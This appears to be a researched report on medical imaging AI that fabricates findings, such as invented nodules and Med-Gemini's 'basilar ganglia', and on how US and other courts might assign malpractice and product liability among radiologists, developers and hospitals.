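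One report, about Sonio Detect, comes close to describing a fabricated finding. The software identifies body parts and standard views in prenatal ultrasound scans. In June 2025 someone told the FDA that its algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". If that is true, the software identified structures in places where they were not. The report contains no mention of harm to any patient, and Reuters found no independent confirmation of the error. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report doesn't indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

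The FDA cleared Sonio Detect to help clinicians while they take and interpret the scan, so the person best placed to notice a wrong label should be looking at the same image. According to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect (v3)*, the agency cleared a third version in March 2026, nine months after the complaint. The FDA is therefore unlikely to have seen a grave defect, but the clearance doesn't show whether the complaint about the older version was correct.

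The injuries in the investigation involved a different kind of product, a navigation system for sinus surgery called TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the company Acclarent added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people. Two of them had strokes and have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

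Nobody has published the number of operations before and after the change, so the increase could reflect wider use, greater attention or a worse product. Even if the AI was at fault, its error would be giving a wrong position during surgery, not inventing a disease. The investigation is therefore useful mainly as a warning that an injury can be real without its cause being established.

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. If accurate, these reports involve missed findings in heart signals, not images. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, that some of the others were data display problems, and that no patient was harmed.

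### The basilar ganglia, and the search for an injured patient

The best-documented fabrication in medical imaging is Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia", which appeared in Google's research paper and blog post in May 2024. According to Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*, no one caught the error for more than a year. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* records that Google later called it a typo.

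Google added its explanatory caption only to the blog post, and InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain* noted in 2025 that the research paper still contained the phrase. The Verge pointed out that the error did not occur in a hospital setting, so no patient was involved. The case is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, because a journalist wrote about it. Google had no reason to report it under Part 803, as Med-Gemini was a research model and had harmed nobody.

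The delay is the most worrying part, because the paper was public and the phrase was recognisably wrong even without the scan. A false finding in a signed hospital report would be harder to catch, since few people read the report and "14-millimetre nodule in the right upper lobe" is a normal phrase to find in one.

Researchers looking for injured patients have found many errors but few clear injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) reviewed evidence on all kinds of medical AI in *From model failure to system harm*. They cite an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA in which 16% described actual harm, but note that such reports rarely separate problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, data transfer or how people used the product. They conclude that AI hazards are real but that nobody can yet estimate how often these hazards injure patients.

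Their review includes an unusually complete example of what happens to bad AI advice, though it concerns written recommendations, not images. In 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, reviewers found that a language model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Clinicians carried 67 of these, more than half, into the final record. Even so, a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the AI. The trial might have missed rare injuries, and the AI also did some good, which could have offset harm in the averages.

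No comparable study appears to have traced what happened to patients after an AI fabricated findings in a draft radiology report, invented a cancer on a pathology slide, or, as a chatbot, reported a nonexistent melanoma in a patient's own photograph. Experiments have shown that doctors sometimes accept false findings, so some have probably led to unnecessary procedures. That is an inference, however, and a plaintiff would need evidence about her own scan.

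### Why a fabricated finding seldom becomes a report

A signed radiology report usually doesn't show which sentences came from an AI, so the family doctor in the biopsy case had no reason to suspect the software. Whether anyone can trace the error later depends on what the practice kept. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Saving AI Output from Mammography Exams Without Causing Unnecessary Patient Worry* (2026), the radiologist Manisha Bahl discussed the options for saving or not saving an AI's mammogram output. Discarding it may spare patients some worry, but it also removes the best evidence of what the radiologist saw.

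Running the same film through the software again may not reproduce an error in the first draft. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software updates. If the developer has updated the product since the biopsy, the new version might well describe the film correctly. Generative AI can also produce different text from the same image, so an accurate second draft wouldn't prove that the first was accurate.

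The injury would attract little suspicion, because a collapsed lung is a common complication of a lung biopsy. Biopsies that find no cancer are also common, and the patient would probably hear that her doctors had been careful and that the news was good. The old scar on her CT scan would make the error even harder to notice, because it appears to explain the nodule. Someone would need a reason to doubt the reported nodule, and would have to check the original X-ray, to discover that it had shown nothing.

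Doctors who do notice an error may not think of it as something to report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, lists three reasons why problems with medical devices in general go unreported: staff don't connect the event with the device, they don't know how to report it, and hospitals have a culture of not reporting. Hardian Health argues that any radiologist can describe mistakes by an AI, but that hardly any have reported them to the FDA, partly because its MedWatch system is so clumsy to use.

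The FDA's definition of a "malfunction", a device's failure to perform as intended, is also difficult to apply. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have worked properly, because one in five patients given that score should be healthy. Only a comparison across many patients would reveal a fault, and MAUDE collects reports one event at a time. Similarly, a detector that raises a false alarm on one normal film in five, as its label states, is performing as its maker said it would.

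This argument is weaker for draft-report generators. When one describes a nodule on a clear film, it gives no probability, and no developer intends that output, so a court or regulator could more easily call it a malfunction. Still, the FDA's forms were designed for other problems. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association told the agency that current reporting tools don't adequately account for hallucinations, bias or declining performance. The association also asked that monitoring not become too burdensome for hospitals.

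The AI tools most likely to invent findings are largely outside this reporting system. US companies can't yet sell draft-report generators, so radiologists use them in research studies, where investigators tell the study's sponsor and review board about unexpected harm. Those reports don't normally appear in MAUDE. General chatbots aren't sold as medical devices, so their makers have no duties under Part 803. If a chatbot calls a harmless mole a melanoma and a doctor removes it, the medical record will probably show only that a worried patient asked for its removal.

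The companies that report most may also be the most careful. Hardian Health found more than 90 reports of small problems to the FDA from the maker of RayStation, which plans radiation treatment, and praised HeartFlow for regularly reviewing its own results. Ranking companies by number of reports would put such companies near the bottom, below those that never looked for problems.

### No serious incidents in 16 million studies

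Harrison.ai, which also makes detection software, states in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* that it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with "no serious incidents or field safety corrective actions reported". A field safety corrective action is roughly the European equivalent of a recall.

If every serious incident were reported, the absence of reports across 16 million studies would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 5.3 million. This follows from the rule that an event that has not occurred in n independent cases has a true rate below about 3/n, with the same confidence.

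The result changes a great deal if most incidents go unreported. If only one serious incident in 100 leads to a report, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no reports after 300 incidents. If one in 1,000 does, the same is true after 3,000. Nobody knows the real reporting rate for fabricated findings, and for the reasons above it could be very low.

The figure makes some failures unlikely. If the software had regularly crashed during emergencies or attached results to the wrong patient, hospitals would probably have noticed and complained. The figure is much less informative about false nodules that radiologists accepted, and it doesn't count the ones they rejected. It also can't be evidence for the company's draft-report generator unless a good share of the 16 million studies went through that product. To judge the risk of fabricated findings, a hospital would need to know how often radiologists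 deleted findings the software had reported, and how often a later CT scan or biopsy contradicted the findings they kept.

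## When is the doctor negligent?

A radiologist who signs a report with a fabricated finding has made a mistake but is not necessarily negligent. To win a malpractice suit, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury the law will compensate. The US and Germany share this framework, and the patient generally bears the burden of proof in both countries, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). In the US, a lay jury usually decides the case after hearing experts hired by each side.

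Courts have said little about how AI affects these cases. Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that radiology has few established precedents. For now, the best guides are experiments with mock jurors and lawsuits over false findings that doctors made without AI.

### The four elements in the biopsy case

Duty is the easiest element to prove. The radiologist never met the woman with the invented nodule, but a doctor can owe a patient proper care without treating her. In *Lauro v. Travelers Insurance Company*, Judge Gulotta (1972) held a pathologist to the ordinary standard of her profession even though she only examined the patient's tissue. The radiologist also adopts the draft as their own report by signing it, so the patient can sue over the nodule without proving that AI invented it.

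To prove breach of duty, the patient has to show that a reasonably competent radiologist would have acted differently. Her main evidence is the film. If it shows no nodule, her expert will say that any competent radiologist would have deleted the sentence reporting one.

Causation is harder, because two mistakes led to the biopsy. Without the false report, the family doctor would not have ordered a CT scan and nobody would have mistaken the old scar for a nodule. But the scan should have exposed the error, and the radiologist's lawyers would blame the doctors who misread the scan. The patient could answer that those doctors were looking for a nodule in that part of the lung because the report had described one there. A jury might hold the radiologist, the later doctors, or all of them responsible. The family doctor has a good defence, since the ACR recommends a CT scan after such a report.

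The damage is plain enough. A collapsed lung is a physical injury, and the chest tube and three days in hospital come with bills.

### Three versions of the same signature

An expert would be unlikely to defend a radiologist who signed the draft without opening the film. The patient would need evidence that this happened, such as a log from the image archive, and would still have to show that looking at the film would have made a difference. If the film was clear, it almost certainly would have. If the film had a doubtful shadow, the defence could argue that a careful radiologist might have reported it too. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, even without AI, radiologists recommended a CT scan for about half of the healthy patients, whom they believed to be older smokers.

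The law is less certain for a radiologist who looked at the film and deferred to the draft. The court in Gulotta asked what skill doctors ordinarily use "under similar circumstances", and it isn't clear whether those circumstances include a finished draft on the screen. If they do, the defence could cite Bernstein's finding that false AI labels sharply increased unnecessary CT recommendations, and argue that most competent radiologists would also have deferred. The patient's lawyer would reply that the radiologist was there to check the draft, and that failing to check it isn't proper care even if the failure is common.

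Which argument a court accepts may depend on the state. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, explain that courts traditionally judged doctors by the custom of their profession, but that courts in some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Under the second test, a court can more easily find a doctor negligent for following a bad practice that is common in the profession. The software's label could also weaken the doctor's defence. For example, the nodule detector VisiRad XR is meant for use only after the doctor's own first reading, so a radiologist who began with its marks would have gone against the maker's instructions.

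A doctor's defence is strongest when competent colleagues make the same error, as in *Lauro*. In November 1968 a surgeon removed a lump from Elena Iseman's breast and sent it to the pathologist Evelyn Nix while Iseman was still under anaesthetic. Nix examined a frozen section, a quick but less accurate preparation, and reported cancer. The surgeon immediately removed the breast. The next day a better slide showed a benign tumour, one so rare in the breast that Nix knew of only about 49 published cases. The granules that distinguish it from cancer would probably not have been visible in the frozen section. A professor of pathology testified that he could have made the same mistake. The jury found for Nix, and Gulotta and one other judge upheld the verdict because she had followed customary procedure and used her best judgment.

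The third judge, Redmann, disagreed. He wrote that a driver who injures someone has to pay even if any competent driver might have made the same mistake, and he saw no reason to excuse a doctor. He also thought Nix should have told the surgeon she was unsure. Pathologists knew that frozen sections could be misleading, and in the published cases they had misread seven of the ten frozen sections of this tumour. Waiting a week or two for a better slide would have done little harm.

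A doctor has a weaker defence when the AI invents a nodule on a clear film than on the facts in *Lauro*, because Iseman's tissue did look like cancer. Redmann's argument also applies to a radiologist who knows that the software sometimes invents findings. He wanted Nix to report her doubt so that the surgeon would wait. That remedy would help less here, because a radiologist who is in doubt usually writes "possible nodule, CT recommended", which protects the radiologist, but the patient still gets the scan.

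In a more recent Canadian case, *Wolber v. Ivanova* (Skolrood, 2024), a doctor lost his appeal even though his colleagues had also seen cancer. In 2016 the pathologist Robert Wolber examined a small sample from a lump in Elena Ivanova's breast. He showed it to six other pathologists at his hospital, who all saw invasive cancer but disagreed about the type. His report diagnosed a rare cancer and recommended removing more tissue to classify it precisely. Ivanova believed her life was in danger and had the whole breast removed, but it contained no cancer.

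The jury found Wolber negligent because his report contradicted itself. "He diagnosed one illness and recommended treatment for another", it wrote. Removing a little more tissue made sense for an uncertain finding, but the report said cancer was present. An AI-generated draft can contradict itself in the same way, for instance by describing a nodule in the findings and omitting it from the conclusion. A radiologist who signs that draft could be negligent for leaving the report unclear, even if the nodule was an understandable mistake. The jury cleared the surgeon, which is encouraging for treating doctors who rely on a specialist's report.

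Wolber didn't contest the finding of negligence on appeal, but argued that Ivanova had never testified that she would have chosen a smaller operation if the report had been uncertain. Skolrood left the jury's finding on causation in place but cut the damages from $400,000 to $250,000. His judgment also describes an earlier case in which the patient lost on causation. Pathologists had told her she had cancer in the lymph nodes of her neck, and surgery to remove them injured a nerve. She testified that she would have refused the operation if the report had said only "suspicious", but the judge in her case concluded that she would probably have had it anyway.

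Causation should be simpler when a finding is wholly fabricated. Ivanova had real lumps that surgeons would have had to remove regardless of the report, so she could claim only for the difference between two operations. The woman in the biopsy case had no symptoms and a normal film, so she would have had no lung procedure without the invented nodule.

### What patients have recovered

Most of the documented lawsuits over false findings concern breast tissue that a pathologist read as cancer, because a surgeon may remove the breast based on that reading alone. Leagle, which publishes court decisions, reports the case of Mary Williams, who had both breasts removed in 1973. A jury found that the operation was unnecessary and that the pathologist had negligently diagnosed cancer that was not there.

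Damages can be large. A Louisiana judge awarded Latoya Monroe $964,487 after a pathologist's false report of cancer led to a mastectomy, according to AORN's *Unneeded Mastectomy Lawsuit Brings Patient Nearly $1 Million*. Relias Media's *Legal Review & Commentary* reports a $6.5 million verdict in the case of a New York woman who had chemotherapy and then a mastectomy for a cancer that doctors could not find afterwards. Both cases were selected for publicity, so they are a poor guide to the typical award. A collapsed lung that heals within days would presumably bring far less than the loss of a breast.

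Doctors' insurers sometimes pay even when experts disagree about whether the doctor made an error. *Failure to correctly read biopsy specimen*, an account of a closed claim published by the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, describes a woman who had both breasts removed after a pathologist diagnosed a very early cancer. A reviewing pathologist said that the condition closely resembles a non-cancerous one and that other pathologists might reach either diagnosis. That sounds like the defence that succeeded in *Lauro*, but TMLT settled the claim.

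Experts may not agree that the finding was false. In one suit that CAP Today describes, a surgeon told a patient after her mastectomy that she had never had cancer and that the laboratory had made an error. The defence's expert then reported finding an early cancer in the removed breast. A patient who sues over a nodule she says the AI invented could face a similar dispute over whether a faint shadow on her image was a nodule, a blood vessel or nothing.

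### When nobody is injured

In the more likely version of the biopsy case, the CT scan shows a clear lung and the doctors do nothing further. The woman has had a week of worry, a dose of radiation and a bill. She could prove that the radiologist was careless and still lose because, as Tacconelli and colleagues put it, liability presupposes injury. US courts are generally reluctant to compensate anxiety alone, though the rules differ between states, and they seldom compensate a slightly higher risk of future disease.

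The cost of the scan is a real but small loss. Malpractice cases need expert witnesses, who are expensive, and a lawyer working for a share of the award has little reason to take a claim worth a few hundred dollars. If the radiologist deletes the nonexistent nodule from the report before signing it, the patient has no grounds to sue.

A small injury can lead to a lawsuit. MDedge describes a 51-year-old New York woman whose doctor read a breast biopsy as cancer and recommended a mastectomy. During the operation, the surgeon had a piece of the lump tested and, when it proved benign, removed only the lump. She sued over unnecessary surgery under general anaesthetic and a two-inch scar. The doctor replied that the cells had looked suspicious enough to require removing the lump, so she would have had a scar anyway.

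A dermatologist who removes a harmless mole after a chatbot has called it a melanoma would have much the same defence. The dermatologist can examine the mole, and if it looks at all suspicious, a competent colleague would probably remove it too. The patient is left with a small scar, and none of her doctors is an obvious defendant. A pathologist who accepts an AI's false diagnosis of melanoma from a slide is more exposed to liability, because the patient may then have a second, larger operation.

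### Claims over missed and false findings

Missed findings appear to lead to many more claims than false ones. In the US, radiologists face 14.83 claims over diagnostic errors per 1,000 person-years, or about one per 67 years of practice, according to *Malpractice in Radiology*. The main complaint is failure to diagnose. Breast findings lead to more of these claims than findings in any other organ, at 4.13 per 1,000 person-years.

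A Finnish study, *Investigating errors in medical imaging*, breaks down patients' reasons for 1,054 claims in more detail. The table shows the two reasons that concern diagnosis. The others include complications and poorly performed examinations.

| Type of imaging | All claims | Delayed diagnosis | Incorrect or inadequate diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 314 | 218 (69%) | 35 (11%) |
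| Plain X-rays | 170 | 85 (50%) | 56 (33%) |
| MRI | 162 | 42 (26%) | 51 (31%) |
| All types | 1,054 | 404 (38%) | 177 (17%) |

An "incorrect" diagnosis can be a false finding, a real finding given the wrong name, or a mistaken all-clear. Even if all 177 claims over incorrect diagnosis had involved false findings, claims over delay would still outnumber them by more than two to one. But for MRI scans, claims over incorrect diagnosis slightly outnumbered those over delay. For plain X-rays, the images that current draft-report generators mostly read, there were about two claims over incorrect diagnosis for every three over delay.

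Data from pathology and dermatology are harder to interpret because they combine missed diagnoses with false ones. TMLT cites insurers' figures for 1985 to 2010 in which errors in diagnosing breast cancer were the second most common allegation against pathologists. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* reports that misdiagnosed melanoma is the most common reason for claims against specialists who read skin biopsies, and that an average pathologist spends about 9% of a 40-year career with a claim open. *Accelerated Use of Non-Surgical Techniques for Nevi Removal* reports that skin cancers also ranked first in US dermatology claims from 2006 to 2015, both in number and in money recovered.

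Doctors who fear missing a melanoma have a reason to report one when in doubt. *Not Your Mother's Melanoma* describes a 2012 study in which specialists re-examined skin biopsies from two decades earlier. They often changed benign diagnoses to malignant but rarely the reverse, and some overturned their own earlier readings. The review attributes this to diagnostic uncertainty and changing standards rather than to lawsuits. The shift makes it harder to sue over a false melanoma diagnosis, because the patient needs an expert to say that a competent colleague would have called the mole benign.

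False findings may be common and harmful even though they lead to few claims. A patient who has an unnecessary biopsy may never learn of the error, whereas a patient whose doctor missed a cancer eventually gets sicker and looks for the reason.

### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment with false AI labels on chest X-rays, also led two studies of how jurors might judge radiologists who use AI. In both, the radiologist missed a real finding, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about cases where the AI fabricates one.

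In the first study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, members of the public read about a radiologist whose patient was suing. One group of 652 people judged a missed brain bleed that had left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and another group of 682 judged a missed lung cancer that had led to the patient's death. Each person read one of five versions, assigned at random and described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The table shows how often participants sided with the patient in four versions of the brain-bleed case, using figures from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

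| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

An AI alarm that the radiologist had rejected raised the share of people siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points. With roughly 130 people in each group, that difference is too large to put down to chance, but the six-point drop when the AI had also missed the bleed could be due to chance. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

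In the fifth version, the AI flagged the abnormality, but participants also learned that half of its alarms were false. Learning about error rates made participants more lenient towards the radiologist. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right until they hear otherwise. When a disease is rare, well over half of the AI's alarms can be false, and a radiologist who had rejected a true alarm would want the jury to know that.

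The same error rate could hurt the defense of a radiologist who accepted a false alarm. If most of a product's alarms are wrong, signing off on one without checking the film carefully seems more careless, and in that case the patient's lawyer would show the jury the error rate. Nobody appears to have tested this with mock jurors.

The second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and saw no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result and saw no bleed either time. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with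 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

The 53% is still a majority against the radiologist, but it is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first study when there was no AI. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and asked somewhat different questions, but it suggests that a second reading mostly removes the extra blame for rejecting the AI's alarm. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

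When the AI fabricates a finding, reading the scan before and after seeing the AI's draft could help or hurt the doctor. A radiologist who recorded a clear lung and then rejected the nodule in the draft would have good evidence of care. But if the radiologist then signed a report that included the nodule, the record would show that they had changed a correct reading to a wrong one.

### A doctor who followed bad advice

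The closest study of how people judge a doctor who accepted an AI's mistake concerns a drug dose, not an image. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In all four versions the treatment harmed the patient, so the doctor had either followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

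Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new participants. The table shows the average ratings from US adults.

| AI's advice | Physician's decision | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| High dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
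| High dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both years, participants were most forgiving of the physician who had followed bad advice to give standard treatment and harshest on the one who had rejected good advice to give it. The gap between these two, which is the apparent penalty for rejecting standard advice, fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. When the advice was to give the high dose, accepting it had a small advantage in 2020 and no significant one in 2023.

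Jurors might be less lenient than the results suggest towards a radiologist who accepted an invented nodule, even though recommending a CT scan for a nodule is standard care. The radiologist had the film and could have seen that there was no nodule, whereas a physician can't see from the patient's file that a dose will fail. The 2023 participants also read that nobody disputed what had caused the harm, while in the biopsy case the radiologist's lawyers would certainly dispute it.

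Tobia and colleagues also excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey for failing checks on whether they were paying attention and had understood the story. The results held when everyone was included.

### Does the law push doctors to agree with AI?

Grayson Baird of Brown University, a co-author of both mock-jury studies on radiologists, said in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When that fear makes doctors more cautious, patients go through extra scans and anxiety. Bernstein told Bettelheim he was concerned about more of this defensive medicine, meaning tests or treatment that a doctor orders mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

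Radiologists worried about lawsuits before AI arrived. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imagers in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find one that the radiologist rejected.

Radiologists would be under pressure to agree with the AI even if jurors ignored it. Suppose a radiologist sees 20 alarms, each with a 5% chance of being right. Rejecting them all would miss one real finding on average, and accepting them all would add 19 false ones. Rejection is legally safer only if the 19 false findings would together cost more in lawsuits than the one missed finding. On chest X-rays they probably wouldn't, because a CT scan would clear most of the 19 patients before anyone was injured. If real jurors behaved like the mock jurors,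 the pressure would be stronger, because a radiologist who missed a brain bleed would be about 30% more likely to lose at trial after rejecting an AI alarm than without AI (72.9% against 56%).

Agreeing with the AI is sometimes the right choice for the patient. If the disease is deadly and treatable, finding one case may justify 19 unnecessary scans. The incentive to agree does harm when the radiologist is confident that the lung is clear but orders the scan anyway.

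The mock-jury results are relevant to settlements as well as trials. Juries decide few malpractice cases. Most end in settlements, as both Penn State and Tobia and colleagues acknowledge. But lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind, so a fact that would turn a jury against the radiologist also raises the price of a settlement. A hospital could use the mock-jury results to decide whether to settle.

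A more serious objection is that survey answers aren't verdicts. Participants read a short story alone and gave an opinion, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, argue with one another and usually have to reach a large majority or a unanimous decision. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size, and 72.9% of individuals siding with the patient doesn't mean that she would win 72.9% of trials. An expert could also explain to jurors why radiologists reject so many alarms, which the experiment suggests would help the defence.

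How much malpractice law influences doctors is also uncertain. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that physicians calculate their legal risk with each patient, and think the law more likely influences them through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. The experiments with radiologists give mixed evidence. Keeping the AI's answer on file made little difference in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, but some readers in the Munich aneurysm study said that legal worries would affect what they did.

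Reading each scan twice would protect radiologists better than agreeing with every alarm, and it would spare patients some unnecessary tests. Bettelheim questions whether radiologists can find the time. This is hardest with draft-report generators, because hospitals would buy them largely to save time, and a radiologist who reads the film before opening the draft saves less. The American Medical Association instead called in November 2026 for legislation to shield doctors when AI products harm patients.

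## When can the developer or the hospital be made to pay?

A developer has to pay if the patient proves that a defect in its software, or its own careless or misleading conduct, caused her injury. A hospital has to pay if one of its employees was negligent, or if it was careless in choosing the software, monitoring it or requiring its use. No US appeals court appears to have decided either kind of claim over a finding fabricated by AI, so the best guides are older cases about pacemakers, drugs, flight charts and heart tests.

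In practice, whoever treated the patient usually pays. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states the care provider is "the liable party" when something goes wrong with an AI tool (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The patient can generally sue the developer too, but that claim has more steps.

### Is the software a product?

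Under product liability, a patient can sometimes win without proving that the developer was careless, but only if the software counts as a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, defines products as tangible goods and other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Software built into a scanner fits this definition easily, but software that a hospital uses over the internet is harder to classify.

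Two decisions of one federal appeals court suggest how a judge might reason. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the court treated a misleading flight chart as a defective product after a plane crash. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), it declined to treat a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the chart, a technical tool, from the ideas in the book, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. Although a drafted radiology report is text, doctors use it more like a chart than a book.

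Later rulings differ on what counts as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk score for people awaiting trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case settled before a higher court could review that ruling. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy consumers will drive the next wave of AI lawsuits* describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, a product liability suit over software for entering hospital orders, and calls the boundary between professional and product liability blurred.

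If a court decides that the software isn't a product, the patient can still sue the developer for ordinary negligence. She then has to show what a careful company would have done differently, often with the same evidence she would use to prove a design defect in a product liability claim.

### The safer design

Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. A Texas statute has a similar requirement. The patient therefore needs an expert who can name a better design and show that it would probably have kept the nodule out of the report.

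Published experiments suggest some safer designs, but most have drawbacks. Idoko and colleagues' model invented fewer findings when it wasn't given other patients' reports, but it also identified diseases less accurately. Wang and Li's strict voting scheme cut false findings sharply but missed about half of the real ones. A developer would tell the jury that the safer design the patient proposes would have missed other patients' cancers.

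A patient's case against the developer is stronger if the error was easy to prevent. Deleting references to earlier scans from the training reports almost eliminated invented comparisons in one model, with only a slight loss of accuracy. A developer that skipped this step would have trouble defending a draft report that calls fluid "unchanged" in a patient with no earlier scan. Invented nodules have no similarly simple fix. The developer could mark each finding with a box on the image, but boxes had no clear effect on false alarms in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

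If the developer has improved the software since the biopsy, the patient would like to show the jury that the new version reads her film correctly. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using later fixes as proof of a defect, so that a fix doesn't count against the company that made it. She can use the update for some other purposes, such as proving that a better design was feasible if the developer denies it.

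Suing the foundation model's developer would be harder still. Under the *Restatement*, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and the integration caused the defect. A company that only sold access to a general model could argue that the device maker chose to use it on X-rays.

### Warnings and the learned intermediary rule

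A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. For drugs and medical devices, most states apply the learned intermediary rule, under which a maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor rather than the patient. The woman in the biopsy case therefore has to show that the company's warning to her doctors about fabricated findings was inadequate, and that a better one would have prevented her injury.

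"AI can make mistakes" is a weak warning because it doesn't help a radiologist know which sentences to distrust. A useful warning might include how often the AI reports nodules on normal films and an instruction to read the film before opening the AI's draft. *Blackburn v. Shire*, a case about a bowel drug and kidney damage, raised the question of whether a maker has to give such practical instructions. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, argued in its brief that the duty to warn covers instructions for safe use as well as a statement of the danger.

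In 2022 Alabama's highest court agreed that the duty to warn can include instructions for reducing a risk. It also held that a patient can win by showing that the doctor would have monitored him differently, even if the doctor would still have prescribed the drug. By the same reasoning, the woman in the biopsy case wouldn't have to prove that her radiologist would have refused to use the software. She could argue that, with clearer instructions, the radiologist would have read the film first and seen a clear lung. But the evidence that reading first prevents such errors is limited. Her claim would also be weaker if the radiologist never looked at the instructions, because courts often reject a warning claim when the doctor didn't read the warning the maker gave.

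The rule also assumes that the doctor decides whether to use the product, but a radiologist may have had no choice if the hospital has built the AI draft into its reporting system.

### Does the doctor's signature protect the developer?

The developer's most natural defence is that a radiologist had the film, reviewed the draft and signed it. In law, however, another person's carelessness breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable or otherwise extraordinary. Published experiments have repeatedly found that doctors accept some of an AI's errors, so a developer would struggle to argue that the radiologist's carelessness was unforeseeable. If the developer advertises the time its drafts save, a patient's lawyer can also argue that it expected radiologists to skip part of the reading.

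A radiologist's signature is a better defence for the developer if the radiologist did something the developer had clearly warned against, such as signing without opening the film. Even then, many juries would divide the blame instead of clearing the developer. In some states, each defendant then pays only its own share, while in others the patient can collect the whole award from any one of them.

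### Does FDA permission block the claim?

Federal law sometimes preempts, or blocks, state-law claims. The federal medical device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Supreme Court has interpreted this ban differently for each of the FDA's main routes to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's claims proceed after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had 510(k) clearance, which meant that the FDA had found it equivalent to an older device but had not required a particular design. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

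*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with premarket approval that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety in detail and Medtronic could not freely change the design, so a jury verdict demanding a safer one would have added a state requirement to the federal ones. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke a federal rule and state law imposes the same duty.

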